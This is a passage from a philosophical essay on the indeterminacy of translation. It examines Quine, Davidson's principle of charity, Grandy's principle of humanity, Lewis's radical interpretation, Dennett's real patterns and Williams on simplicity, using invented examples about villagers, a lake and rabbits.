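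The second assumption is the most doubtful, and Quine's remark about bad psychology is a reason to doubt it. If a needlessly complicated grammar is bad psychology, then a grammar seems to be a hypothesis about what the villagers have in their heads. A villager who knows the plural ending "-mi" either has an exception for fish stored in her brain or doesn't. Simplicity would then count as evidence in the usual way, and one grammar could be right even if another produced exactly the same speech.

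Quine could reply that he meant only that a simple grammar is a good guide to what the villagers will say next, because people tend to extend simple patterns to new cases. But then simplicity is evidence only about their behaviour, so it can't help the linguist choose between manuals that fit all of that behaviour.

Even on the stronger reading, simplicity would not always be a reason to prefer the simpler manual. A villager learns her own language and never learns M1 or M2. A manual may be complicated only because her language differs from English. Japanese classifiers, for example, are awkward to explain in English, but Japanese children learn them. Learnability counts against a manual only if the manual implies that the villager's own grammar or the meanings of her words are needlessly complicated.

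Facts about the brain would not settle every question of translation either. In 1970, Quine accepted that each genuinely distinct mental state might have its own physical mechanism, but he denied that we should expect a separate one for every distinction people can draw in everyday talk about the mind. So he could accept that there are facts about how the villagers store plurals and still doubt that anything in their brains corresponds to "tired ancestor" rather than "exhausted soil".

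Whether any physical fact favours one manual over the other is partly a question for scientists. If the villagers' brains handled the sentence about the field like sentences about people, and not like sentences about mud and stones, that would be a physical reason to prefer M1. Quine might answer that such a difference would show up somewhere in behaviour, if only in reaction times, in which case M2 never fitted all the behaviour. But no such discovery about the brain would help us choose between interpretations related by a proxy function, because reinterpreting "Tabitha" to denote everything except the cat changes no mechanism in the speaker's brain.

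## Does the principle of charity select one interpretation?

If two manuals fit everything the villagers do, a linguist might still prefer the one on which the villagers are right more often. Philosophers call this rule the principle of charity. Quine treated it mostly as advice to translators. Davidson argued that nobody could understand a speaker without it, which suggests that charity might make one manual the correct one even though simplicity could not.

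### From one name to a whole language

The philosopher Neil Wilson coined the phrase "principle of charity" in 1959, while asking how to tell what a speaker is using a name to refer to. His rule was to choose whatever makes the largest number of the speaker's statements true. Suppose a villager says that Oru built the bridge, owned the mill and died in the flood. One man built the bridge and owned the mill but died of a fever. Another died in the flood but never built or owned anything. By Wilson's rule, "Oru" names the first man, and the villager is wrong about how he died.

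Quine relied on the same idea when he advised against translations on which the villagers believe glaring falsehoods, and he credited Wilson with the phrase "principle of charity". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that if a translation gave the villagers too many silly beliefs, the translator was more likely to be mistaken than the villagers were.

Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, considers Wilson's principle significantly different from Quine's and Davidson's versions. The example of Oru shows one difference. The listener already understands "built the bridge" and has to interpret only the name. A linguist who understands none of the villagers' words can't begin by counting their true statements, because she doesn't yet know what the statements mean.

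### Davidson's method

Davidson called his version of the linguist's task radical interpretation. Gross divides it into two questions in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*. What would someone have to know to understand another person's speech? And what evidence could support that knowledge without assuming facts about meaning?

The main difficulty is that what people say depends on both what they mean and what they believe. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974) illustrates this with a ketch and a yawl, two kinds of sailing boat that differ in where the smaller mast stands. A ketch sails by and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may be using "yawl" in the usual sense and have mistaken the ketch for one. But if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more likely sees the boat correctly and uses "yawl" for the boats you call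 ketches.

You can settle this fairly easily because you already understand most of what your friend says. But the interpreter has to work out what the villagers believe and what their words mean at the same time. Her method has four parts.

1. She records which sentences a villager holds true, and when. For example, he holds "Pelu" true at times when it is raining near him. She can notice this without knowing what "Pelu" means or which belief it expresses.
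2. She assumes that he is mostly right. Wherever she can, she gives a sentence a truth condition that obtains, in her own opinion, just when he holds the sentence true. So she guesses that "Pelu" is true if and only if it is raining near the speaker.
3. She divides the sentences into words. She then writes axioms that state what each name refers to and which things each predicate is true of, and adds rules for words like "not" and "every". From this finite list she can derive a truth condition for every sentence the villagers could utter.
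4. She revises the axioms when they make the villager wrong too often, or wrong in ways that nothing explains.

Davidson adapted the third part from the logician Alfred Tarski, who had used translation to define truth. Davidson reversed this and used truth to explain meaning. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, one axiom is that "der Schnee" refers to snow, and another is that "ist weiss" is true of white things. Together they imply that "Der Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

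This reversal creates a problem. "Der Schnee ist weiss" is also true if and only if grass is green, because both sentences are true. An interpreter who asked only for true statements of this form could end up with a theory on which Germans who mention snow are talking about grass. Davidson proposed testing the theory as a whole, including against the many other sentences that contain "Schnee". People hold those sentences true where there is snow and not where there is grass.

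Davidson's theory states when the villagers' sentences are true, instead of pairing them with English sentences as a translation manual does. But two interpreters could still write different theories that fit the same record of which sentences the villagers hold true.

### Why charity is not optional

An interpreter can't check whether the villagers are mostly right before relying on charity, because she can't tell that they are wrong about anything until she has interpreted them. Davidson concluded that charity "is not an option, but a condition of having a workable theory". He wrote that until the interpreter has matched the villagers' sentences with her own in some systematic way, "there are no mistakes to make".

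Davidson also thought that disagreement makes sense only against a background of agreement. To say that your friend mistook a ketch for a yawl, you have to credit him with many true beliefs about boats, masts and water. The fewer of these you credit him with, the less reason you have to say that he has any belief about a yawl. Davidson later wrote that charity requires us to see others as "much like ourselves in point of overall coherence and ..." (quoted in Lander University, 2005). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* separates these two requirements into coherence, which concerns whether a speaker's beliefs fit together, and correspondence, which concerns whether they fit the world.

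Georgetown University's *Davidson on Truth, Meaning, and Conceptual Schemes* suggests, among other criticisms, that Davidson confuses having reason to believe that people speak a language with their actually speaking one. He may have shown that we could never recognise a people whose beliefs were mostly false, but it doesn't follow that no such people could exist. To rule them out, he needs the premise that a sufficiently well-placed interpreter could discover what people believe and mean. With that premise, a condition of interpreting someone is also a condition of their having beliefs at all. The premise resembles Quine's view that there is nothing more to meaning than public behaviour, and someone who rejects Quine's view will probably reject this premise too.

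If Davidson is right, an interpreter cannot start without charity. Simplicity, considered as a convenience, is not necessary in this way, because she can still use a needlessly complicated theory to say what people believe, even if it is tiresome.

Davidson's argument shows that an interpreter must count people "right in most matters", but two different theories could both do that. If one makes them right about 90 sentences in 100 and the other about 93, the argument doesn't imply that the second is correct.

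Davidson told interpreters to make speakers right as far as possible, "subject to considerations of simplicity", guesses about social influences, and knowledge of errors that are easy to explain. So an interpreter may attribute a few more false beliefs to them to get a simpler theory. If simplicity is only a convenience, it is hard to see how this trade could reveal what the speakers believe. Either simplicity is sometimes evidence of what they believe, or some of the interpreter's conclusions about their beliefs partly reflect her own convenience.

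### Counting true beliefs

Suppose an interpreter has translated the villagers' predicates by watching them talk about pots, puddles and streams. She still has to interpret two names, "Osa" and "Bren". There are three bodies of water nearby:

- The lake is wide and still, has fish in it, and is 60 metres deep.
- The river flows past the mill and has fish in it.
- The well is narrow and has no fish.

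The villagers hold five sentences true. In the lake manual, "Osa" refers to the lake and "Bren" to the river. The river manual swaps these references. In the well manual, "Osa" refers to the well and "Bren" to the river.

| Sentence the villagers hold true | Lake manual | River manual | Well manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Osa has fish in it" | true | true | false |
| "Osa is wider than Bren" | true | false | false |
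| "Bren flows" | true | false | true |
| "Bren passes the mill" | true | false | true |
| "Osa has no bottom" | false | false | false |
| True beliefs | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The lake manual does much better by the standard of charity, and more sentences about boats and buckets would probably increase its advantage. Charity is useful here, and it doesn't require the villagers to be right about everything.

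The lake manual has a proxy version, based on an example of Davidson's that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. In his example, "Rome" refers to the area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" is true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. Similarly, "Osa" could refer to the area 100 miles south of the lake, and "has fish in it" could be true of areas 100 miles south of things with fish in them. If the interpreter treats "Bren" and the other predicates the same way, the first four sentences are still true and the fifth is still false, so the proxy manual also scores 4.

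Adding more sentences or giving some more weight than others won't separate the two manuals, because a proxy function preserves the truth value of every sentence. Any score that depends only on which sentences are true will be the same for both manuals. An interpreter could object that the villagers have never been 100 miles south and have no interest in what is there. That objection adds a requirement about what people can refer to, so the interpreter is no longer relying only on counting truths.

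### Fahrenheit and Celsius

Davidson accepted that charity leaves more than one interpretation open, and he thought this harmless. He compared rival theories of interpretation to temperature scales, much as Johnson did with rival grammars. We choose a scale and keep to it, and we don't conclude that the temperature itself is indeterminate. Similarly, an interpreter can take "Rome" to refer to Rome or to an area 100 miles south of it, as long as she doesn't switch partway through.

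Davidson thought that another kind of indeterminacy affects whether a speaker's remarks are true. Suppose someone calls emeralds "blue". You can interpret her as meaning green and believing, truly, that emeralds are green, or as meaning blue and believing, falsely, that they are blue. Davidson held that no fact determines which interpretation is correct.

More evidence would often help. If she also calls grass "blue" and the sky "green", she has probably swapped the words. If she puts emeralds in the same pile as sapphires and tells you they match, she may be seeing the colour wrongly. Davidson's claim is plausible only for cases that evidence like this cannot settle, and it isn't obvious how many there are.

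The comparison with temperature works best for reference. An exact rule converts the lake manual to its proxy, as one converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and people who use different versions can agree about which sentences are true. But if we accept the comparison, what a word refers to is like the number on a thermometer, a feature of how we record the facts. Someone who shares Nimtz's alarm will say that this gives up what is at stake, since people take themselves to be thinking about the lake and not about somewhere 100 miles away.

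The comparison with temperature scales suggests how to think about the freedom that remains in interpretation, but it doesn't show how much there is. Physicists can state exactly how much freedom they have in choosing a scale, but nobody has shown how much an interpreter has. Proxy functions account for some of it, and there may also be theories that differ over whole sentences, as Quine conjectured.

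Quine thought there was no fact about which translation manual is right. Davidson agreed that no single theory of interpretation is the right one, but he thought there were still facts about meaning, which interpreters can state in several ways, just as they can state a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. They differ mainly over whether what the acceptable theories have in common is enough to count as meaning.

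### Errors we would make ourselves

In his 1973 paper "Reference, Meaning, and Belief", the philosopher Richard Grandy proposed a different rule, the principle of humanity. An interpreter should attribute to a speaker "the propositional attitudes one supposes one would have oneself in those circumstances" (quoted in Wikipedia's *Richard Grandy*). Propositional attitudes are states such as beliefs and desires. So an interpreter should expect the villagers to make the mistakes she would have made in their place.

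Grandy made the point with a remark at a party, and this invented example works the same way. A guest sees a man holding a violin case and says, "The man with the violin is Swiss." The case is empty and the man is Danish. The only man at the party who has a violin is upstairs, and he is Swiss. The guest's remark is true if we take it to be about the man upstairs, but the guest has never seen or heard of him. It makes more sense to say that the guest is talking about the man in front of him and is wrong about the violin and the man's nationality.

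The principle of humanity can also change how we interpret what the villagers say about their lake. A fourth manual could translate "has no bottom" as "is deeper than our longest rope" when the villagers say it of water. Their longest rope is 40 metres and the lake is 60 metres deep, so all five sentences would be true, one more than under the lake manual.

Someone who had lowered every rope in the village and never touched the bottom might well conclude that there was none, so the principle of humanity gives the interpreter no reason to remove the error. She also learned "has no bottom" from the way villagers describe broken pots, so the fourth manual needs an exception for water. She could test that manual by asking whether a rope a hundred times longer would touch the bottom. If the villagers are sure that it wouldn't, the manual attributes to them a true belief they don't hold.

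Davidson's version of charity already allowed for errors that are easy to explain, so the two principles often select the same interpretation. They differ when a speaker would naturally hold a false belief and would hold a true one only by coincidence.

### What Lewis required

The American philosopher David Lewis thought that interpreters had more to go on than what people hold true. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and how he would behave in other circumstances. We must work out what Karl believes, what he wants and what his sentences mean. Lewis asks whether the physical facts determine the answers, not how anyone could find them in practice, and proposes six constraints that a correct solution must satisfy.

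1. Charity: Karl believes and wants what he ought to by our lights, with allowance for the mistakes that we would have made in his position.
2. Rationalisation: Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for the way he behaves.
3. Truthfulness: Karl and the people he talks to try to say only what is true, and expect this of one another.
4. Generativity: A finite set of rules gives the truth conditions of Karl's sentences, and the rules are preferably fairly uniform and simple.
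5. Manifestation: Karl is normally disposed to say what he believes, unless he has a reason to hide it.
6. Triangle: Karl's beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Lewis's principle of charity includes Grandy's main idea, since under it we attribute to Karl the errors we would have made in his place. The constraints also overlap, and Lewis admitted that some may be redundant.

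He stated rationalisation in terms of expected utility, which is the sum of the values of an action's possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose Karl walks past the well and fetches water from the lake. Water has a value of 10 to him, the walk to the lake −3, and the walk to the well −1. If he thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the well is dry, going to the well has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 and going to the lake has one of 10 − 3 = 7, which explains his choice.

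But Karl might be sure that the well is full and enjoy visiting the lake. If the visit is worth an extra 5, the lake is worth 12 and the well 9. Both explanations fit his choice equally, so we can't choose between them by rationalisation alone and also need charity. If Karl looked into the well this morning and saw that it was dry, he ought to believe that it is dry, so the first explanation is better.

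Lewis set the zero and unit for desires arbitrarily, so choosing a scale for them is like choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. If we double the values in the first explanation and add 100, the lake is worth 114 and the well 102, and Karl still goes to the lake.

Lewis thought that Davidson relied too much on language. An interpreter who starts with the sentences that Karl, the speaker, holds true may find several theories that fit them. Lewis preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from everything he does, and only then ask what his sentences mean. Apparent indeterminacy in Karl's speech might disappear when we also observe his other behavior, such as where he goes for water.

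Lewis's more precise version of charity requires that one method of reasoning would lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from the evidence of Karl, the person being interpreted, to roughly his. It also requires shared basic values that explain his desires and ours in the same way. The requirement on reasoning is very weak unless something limits what counts as a method. Because Karl's evidence differs from ours, there is always some rule that gives our beliefs for our evidence and any beliefs you like for his. To rule this out, we have to exclude arbitrary methods, and the obvious way is to prefer simple or natural ones.

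### Could two solutions satisfy every constraint?

Lewis accepted two kinds of indeterminacy. First, given Quine's examples, he thought it "hopeless to deny" that the truth conditions of whole sentences leave open what the words in them mean. The proxy version of the lake manual is an example. Second, he accepted the indeterminacy that arises when no solution fits all the constraints perfectly and different compromises are equally good, as may happen with the confused desires of a compulsive thief.

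Lewis refused to accept that two solutions could both fit the constraints perfectly and yet differ about what Karl, the person being interpreted, believes or wants, or about when his sentences are true. He wrote that a proof of this possibility would only show "that we have not yet found all the constraints".

No example of two perfect solutions could count against Lewis's position as it stands, because he would take any such example as a sign that a constraint was missing. But he also held that the constraints define belief, desire and meaning, and that they must come from what everyone already knows about people. He thought that bringing in specialised scientific findings would change the subject. This limits which constraints he can add. If common sense favoured neither of two perfect solutions, a new rule devised to separate them would not be part of what we ordinarily mean by belief.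 In the 1980s Lewis did add a constraint that words refer to more natural things where possible, so something close to simplicity is part of what makes an interpretation correct.

Lewis was also less strict in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983). He wrote that if conflicting interpretations tie for best, Karl's attitudes and meanings are indeterminate to the extent that those interpretations conflict. We could then attribute to Karl only what is common to all the best interpretations or, more daringly, everything found in any of them. The first option is close to Johnson's view that only the features shared by rival grammars describe the speaker.

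### Speakers unlike us

An interpreter who tries to make as many of the speakers' sentences true as possible can overlook their real errors. Suppose she first translates something the villagers say as "The healer took a stone out of his belly". She saw no stone, so she changes the translation to "The healer cured his stomach ache", which is true. The next day the villagers look for the person who put the stone there and drive him out of the village. Their behaviour makes sense if they believe there was a stone, but very little sense if they were only talking about a cure. This is a good reason to follow Lewis and explain actions as well as speech.

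The principle of humanity works poorly for speakers whose abilities or interests differ from ours. Suppose some villagers can sense the earth's magnetic field, and even blindfolded in a strange place they say "Tarn" only when they face north. An interpreter who asked what she would believe in their position would conclude that she would have no idea where north was. A truth-counting interpreter would do better, because "Tarn" is true if and only if the speaker is facing north.

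The interpreter could say that their circumstances include this extra sense, but then she has to decide how much else to include. If she imagines having Karl's senses, temperament, training and habits of thought, then what she would believe in his place is what he believes, and the principle doesn't help her find out what that is. If she leaves these things out, she may attribute her own nature to him. Lewis saw part of this problem. He noted that training may affect whether someone generalises too hastily or likes raw eel, so he required only an approximate match between Karl and us.

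Lewis later suggested interpreting individuals as members of a kind. He compared Karl to a defective pocket calculator. A state of its hardware counts as storing a particular number because it does so in other calculators of the same model, even if it works differently in this one. Likewise, Karl might count as believing that he is a fool because he is in the state that plays the role of that belief in most people, even if nothing he does suggests it. This helps with unusual individuals, but not with a whole people unlike us. Lewis also granted that the question of which kind Karl belongs to may have more than one reasonable answer, and that this is a further source of indeterminacy.

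Charity also depends on what the interpreter believes, because she can count as true only what she takes to be true. Lewis accepted this and asked whether we should go by "an opinion we don't hold". An interpreter who knows about soil and doesn't believe that ancestors own fields will find that the soil manual M2 makes the villagers right more often than the ancestor manual M1 does. Another interpreter, who believes that ancestors do own fields and has never heard of soil exhaustion, will prefer M1, though the two may have the same evidence about the villagers.

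If the standard is what is actually true, whatever the interpreter thinks, then charity favours M2 and the other interpreter is mistaken. But an interpreter who follows charity may then credit the villagers with the right explanation only because it is right, which is the mistake the principle of humanity was meant to prevent.

The principle of humanity doesn't select one manual either. An interpreter who follows it asks what she would believe if she had grown up in the village, and that depends on what the villagers' parents taught them. The parents taught in the language she is translating, so the two manuals translate their lessons differently. On M1, the lessons were about ancestors who grow tired, so a child would naturally come to believe in tired ancestors. On M2, they were about soil, so a child would naturally come to believe that soil can be exhausted. Unless something outside these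 lessons favours one reading of them, she could accept either manual.

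## Could the simplest interpretation be correct by definition?

Even without evidence that a simpler translation manual is likelier to be true, someone can argue that simplicity settles which manual is correct. They can define the correct interpretation as the simplest one that fits what people say and do. The simplest manual would then be correct by definition, just as the runner who finishes first is the winner by definition.

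This reply is compatible with Quine's physicalism, because physical facts determine what the villagers are disposed to do, and those facts, together with the definition, determine which manual is correct. The reply could also remove the double standard that Chomsky complained of, if simplicity helps make theories of nature correct in the same way.

### Laws of nature as a summary

Lewis had a theory of this kind about the laws of nature. Suppose we had a record of everything that ever happens and wanted to summarise it. A very short summary would leave out almost everything, and a complete one would be unmanageably long. Lewis thought the laws are the general truths in the summary that best balances simplicity with strength, meaning how much information it contains.

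Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, explains what simplicity adds by comparing two theories of physics. The first describes all particles accurately. The second adds a proposed law about what an atom would do if it travelled faster than light, which no atom ever does. Both theories fit everything that happens, and Lewis did not believe in any further facts that could make the proposed law true or false. But the second theory is longer and adds no information about actual events, so the first is the better summary and the proposed law does not count as a law.

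Williams treats interpretation the same way. A manual on which "Tabitha" denotes everything except the cat fits all the villagers' remarks, but it seems to need an extra step for every word. If it does, it is a worse summary of their speech than the ordinary manual, and so, on Williams's view, incorrect.

Lewis had already said in 1975 that what words mean depends on which grammar is best, but he worried that meanings would then be "no more objective than our notion of a best grammar". Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, sees an advantage in the same idea. If the best simple theory that fits what people say is true by definition, that explains why linguists reach the truth by looking for such a theory.

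### Real patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett also connected interpretation with short descriptions, but he allowed more than one interpretation to succeed. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) presents six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety black or white dots. A program printed the same five black bars in all six and added random noise, more to some than to others. Listing the colour of every dot in a picture takes 900 bits. If there is little noise, it takes fewer bits to say "ten black, ten white, and so on" and then list the exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if nobody ever thinks of that description.

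He thought that beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind in people's behaviour. If you throw a brick at someone, you can easily predict that he will duck, because he sees it coming and doesn't want to be hit. You could never work this out by tracing the light from the brick to his eyes and the signals through his nerves.

Dennett then imagined that Brown and Jones have different interpretations of a woman called Ella. Both predict her behaviour well but make some mistakes, which they each treat as noise. They may disagree even about whether she will kill herself, and their mistakes may have no pattern that would help either of them improve. Dennett concluded that both could have found real patterns, and that the choice between the patterns is up to the observer. He thought Davidson's comparison with Celsius and Fahrenheit missed this possibility, because switching between the two scales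 never changes what someone predicts.

This differs from Quine's case, in which both manuals fit everything the villagers are disposed to do. Someone who defines correctness by simplicity might also hope to choose between Brown's and Jones's interpretations by adding the length of each to the length of a list of its mistakes. Suppose Jones's is 60 bits long and makes 40 mistakes, while Brown's is 260 bits long and makes 20.

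| Bits needed to record each mistake | Jones's total | Brown's total |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 380 | 420 |
| 10 | 460 | 460 |
| 12 | 540 | 500 |

Jones wins with the first code, they tie with the second, and Brown wins with the third, although Ella behaves the same way throughout.

Later writers have tried to revise Dennett's test. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes that a system really has a pattern if a short program can compute our interpretation of it. This proposal still needs a programming language in which to measure the program's length. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the practice of data scientists undermines Dennett's reason for linking real patterns to compression.

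### One word or four

Counting words favours the ordinary translation of "gavagai" only in some languages. In English, "rabbit" is shorter than "everything except a rabbit". But another language could have a single word, "tibbar", for the whole universe except for one rabbit, and no separate word for a rabbit. Its speakers could still describe a rabbit as "everything except a tibbar".

| What the speaker wants to describe | In English | In the other language |
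|---|---|---|
| A rabbit | "rabbit" (1 word) | "everything except a tibbar" (4 words) |
| The universe except for one rabbit | "everything except a rabbit" (4 words) | "tibbar" (1 word) |

Suppose each group sends a linguist to the villagers, and both linguists choose the shortest manual that fits. One will conclude that "gavagai" denotes rabbits, and the other that it denotes tibbars. If the shortest manual is correct by definition, we need to know which language to measure its length in.

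Quine made the general point in his 1963 paper "On Simple Theories of a Complex World". If the basic concepts of one scheme are the derived concepts of another, and vice versa, then one hypothesis may be simpler in the first scheme and its rival simpler in the second. He asked how simplicity could be a sign of objective truth if it is relative to a scheme in this way. The same question arises for anyone who uses simplicity to define correctness.

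Lewis gave an extreme example. For any theory of physics, however long, we can introduce a predicate F that is true of things only if the whole theory is true. The theory can then be stated as a single short axiom, "Something is F".

Dennett considered a similar trick, in which people name the six pictures A to F and transmit one by sending its letter. He replied that a system of names has to cover every possible picture. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ of them, so some names will be as long as the full list of dots. But someone could still give one favourite picture a short name. They could send the favourite as "0" and any other picture as "1" followed by its 900 dots. The favourite then takes one bit and every other picture takes 901. Even if the favourite is pure noise, its description is much shorter than the list of its dots.

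### How much can a change of language matter?

A result from algorithmic information theory, the invariance theorem, limits the effect of changing languages. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed this theory independently in the 1960s. It measures the complexity of a text x by the length of the shortest program that prints x. Write this length as K_A(x) for programs in language A and K_B(x) for programs in language B. If both languages can express every possible computation, there is a constant c such that, for every text x,

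|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses two interpreters, here meaning a program in A that runs programs written in B, and a program in B that runs programs written in A. Let c be the length in bits of the longer one. If a k-bit program in B prints x, then the first interpreter followed by that program prints x in A, using at most k + c bits. The second interpreter gives the same bound in the opposite direction.

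For very long texts, a constant of a few thousand bits may hardly matter. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that A and B will rank two texts in the same order of simplicity. When we change languages, the shortest description of one text may become c bits longer, and that of the other c bits shorter. The order is certain to stay the same only if the original descriptions differed in length by more than 2c bits.

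Suppose the ordinary manual takes 40,000 bits in a language that has basic words for rabbits and huts. The rival manual has the same entries plus one rule that replaces each object with everything except that object. If the rule takes 30 bits, the rival manual is 40,030 bits long. In a language whose basic words are like "tibbar", the figures are reversed. Each length has changed by 30 bits, so c must be at least 30, and the theorem guarantees the order only for gaps of more than 60 bits. The gap between the manuals is only 30 bits. It falls below the threshold because an interpreter between the two languages must contain the same rule that turns one manual into the other.

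The choice of language usually matters less as evidence accumulates. Suppose a linguist wrongly believes that the plural ending "-mi" doesn't apply to fish. Every time a villager mentions several trout, she has to record another mistake, so her hypothesis eventually becomes longer than the correct one in any language. But manuals that fit everything the villagers are disposed to say leave her no such mistakes to record, so the difference in their lengths stays at 30 bits however long she listens.

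### A privileged vocabulary

Lewis answered that some vocabularies describe the world better than others because some properties are more natural than others. Being green, for example, is more natural than being green until a certain date and blue afterwards. The perfectly natural properties are the basic ones that physicists look for, such as mass and charge. To measure a theory's simplicity, we rewrite it using only words for perfectly natural properties and some logical vocabulary, and then see how long it is. An interpretation is more *eligible* if the things it assigns to words have shorter definitions in this vocabulary.

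This excludes Lewis's predicate F, since we have to write out everything it abbreviates. It also seems to exclude "tibbar" as a basic word. If the definition of a rabbit takes n symbols, the obvious definition of a tibbar takes at least n + 1, because it defines a rabbit and then removes it from the universe. Williams considers this a good reply to people who build odd interpretations by altering the ordinary one.

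He adds that Lewis has no proof that the ordinary interpretation is always shorter. For example, the complex numbers i and −i both have the square −1, and we can swap them throughout mathematics without making any truth false. Neither seems to have a shorter definition than the other. Williams suggests that we might accept some indeterminacy in such remote cases.

He finds a worse problem with the version of Lewis's view on which an interpretation fits if it makes a community's most obvious beliefs true. The logician Leon Henkin proved that any consistent theory in standard logic has an interpretation that makes it true. The objects in that interpretation can be numbers. If people believe only that something is a dog and something isn't, we can let "dog" be true of 0 and false of 1. If a larger set of beliefs doesn't require infinitely many things to exist, we can list the numbers that each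 word applies to. The list would be enormous but finite, with some length m.

The length m doesn't depend on what matter is made of, but the length of the ordinary interpretation does, because we have to define rabbits using the most basic physical properties. Suppose a world were just like ours except that quarks consisted of smaller particles, which consisted of even smaller ones. Each new layer would make the definition of a rabbit longer without changing anyone's life or speech. With enough layers, the ordinary interpretation would be longer than m, and the one about numbers would be simpler. If the simplest interpretation were correct by definition, people in that world would see and chase rabbits but never refer to them.

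Williams calls these worlds Pythagorean, and he thinks we have no good reason to be confident that ours isn't one. He doesn't claim that the argument also defeats Lewis's preferred version, which connects each sentence with the circumstances in which people believe it. That is a much stricter test than making a list of obvious beliefs true. But both versions measure simplicity oddly, because an interpretation of everyday speech becomes more complicated whenever physicists discover a deeper layer of matter.

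Lewis's rule also gives a doubtful answer about the villagers' unsown field. Manual M2, on which the soil is exhausted, needs words for soil and what it lacks, which chemistry could help us define. Manual M1 needs words for a dead ancestor who still owns land and gets tired, and it isn't clear that anyone could define those in physical terms, so the rule would probably favour M2. But the villagers may believe in tired ancestors, and we can't learn whether they do from facts about chemistry.

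### Is simplicity still doing the work?

Two people can measure simplicity in the same way and still disagree about which interpretation is correct. In *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, Williams (2010) imagines two theorists, Sensible Sandy and Crazy Cate. Both choose the interpretation that best combines fit with a short description. Sandy measures the description's length in Lewis's vocabulary, while Cate uses a vocabulary in which a proxy function has replaced each natural property with a substitute. They agree about when every sentence is true, but they disagree about what the words refer to, only because their vocabularies differ.

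Following the philosopher Hartry Field, Williams suggests that this choice may be a convention, like driving on the left, if all that matters is when whole sentences are true. He adds that some conventions are better than others. A rule that all drivers change sides at midday, for example, would be complicated and dangerous. Sandy could object that Cate's vocabulary is also needlessly complicated, because in Sandy's terms it is a roundabout way of talking about natural properties. But Cate can make the same objection to Sandy's vocabulary in her own terms, so neither can use simplicity to justify a vocabulary without first choosing one.

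Williams admits that appealing to simplicity helps only if the standard of simplicity is a good one. To defend Lewis's standard, he cites the philosopher Ted Sider, who argues that we should aim for true beliefs whose concepts match the basic structure of the world. That would be a reason other than simplicity to prefer Sandy's vocabulary.

The choice between manuals that differ only by a proxy function therefore depends on the privileged vocabulary, though it seemed to depend on simplicity. We could almost replace counting symbols with the rule that words refer to natural things where possible, but length is still useful because an interpretation covers many words at once. Williams compares three interpretations of "rock", "tree" and "human", ranked by how natural their meanings are.

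| Word | Most natural | Second | Least natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| "rock" | A | B | C |
| "tree" | B | C | A |
| "human" | C | A | B |

A does better than B on two words, B does better than C on two, and C does better than A on two, so the rankings alone don't determine which interpretation is best overall. Lengths could, because we can add them up for each interpretation.

We could avoid definitions in terms of physics by measuring length in English, where "rabbit" is a single word. But Williams asks why English should be the standard rather than French. Suppose French speakers use "vert" for colours slightly bluer than those that English speakers call "green". Measuring length in English would put some pressure on us to interpret "vert" as exactly "green", which would be wrong.

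Williams's later book, *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), uses a different standard in its theory of belief and desire. As Pautz's review of the book describes the theory, the correct interpretation of an agent is roughly the one that makes her most rational, given what she perceives and how she is disposed to act. If a villager looks at a ripe pear and eats it, we should say that she wanted a pear and saw one, not that she wanted a stone and mistook the pear for one.

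This explains why some interpretations are wrong without counting symbols. But the belief that there is a rabbit in the grass and the equivalent belief about a tibbar would lead her to do the same things, and both are true in the same situations. To exclude the tibbar belief, the theory also has to imply that thinking about rabbits is more reasonable than thinking about tibbars.

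## Is the meaning of one's own words and past goals determinate?

So far, we have taken the meanings of English sentences as given and asked which English sentence matches a foreign one. But people learn English by watching and correcting one another, just as the villagers learn their language, so Quine's argument should apply to English too. Quine agreed. He wrote that he had used an exotic language only to make his thesis more plausible, and that in principle it also holds for one's native language.

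### Out by one manual and back by the other

Quine translates English into the foreign language with one manual and then back into English with the other. In the case of the villagers who left their field unsown, manual M2 pairs "The soil in this field is exhausted" with the first thing the villagers said about the field. Manual M1 translates that same remark as "The ancestor who owns this field is tired". Translating with M2 and then M1 therefore turns an English sentence about soil into one about an ancestor, and it turns "Exhausted soil must rest for a year" into "Tired ancestors must sleep for a year".

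If M1 and M2 both fit everything the villagers are disposed to say, the round trip should fit everything English speakers are disposed to say. You could then interpret a neighbour who complains about her soil as complaining about an ancestor, if you adjusted your interpretation of everything else she says.

This argument is only as convincing as the two manuals, and nobody has produced such a pair for a whole language. It also works only for English sentences that have a counterpart in the villagers' language, and a remark about mortgage rates may have none. The point is easier to make about reference, because a proxy function reinterprets English without going through another language.

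### Taking one's own words at face value

If your neighbour's word "rabbit" could refer to something other than rabbits, the same seems true of yours. Quine answered that reference is always relative to a translation manual, and that you can translate English into English with a manual that leaves every word as it is. On that manual, "rabbit" denotes rabbits and "Boston" designates Boston.

Quine added that "rabbit" denotes rabbits "whatever they are". An English speaker learns nothing new from this, much as she learns nothing from hearing that "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

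Without a stopping place, there would be a regress. To say what the words of one language refer to, we have to use the words of another, and then someone can ask what those refer to. Quine wrote in 1969 that in practice we end the regress by "acquiescing in our mother tongue and taking its words at face value".

### "I know what I mean"

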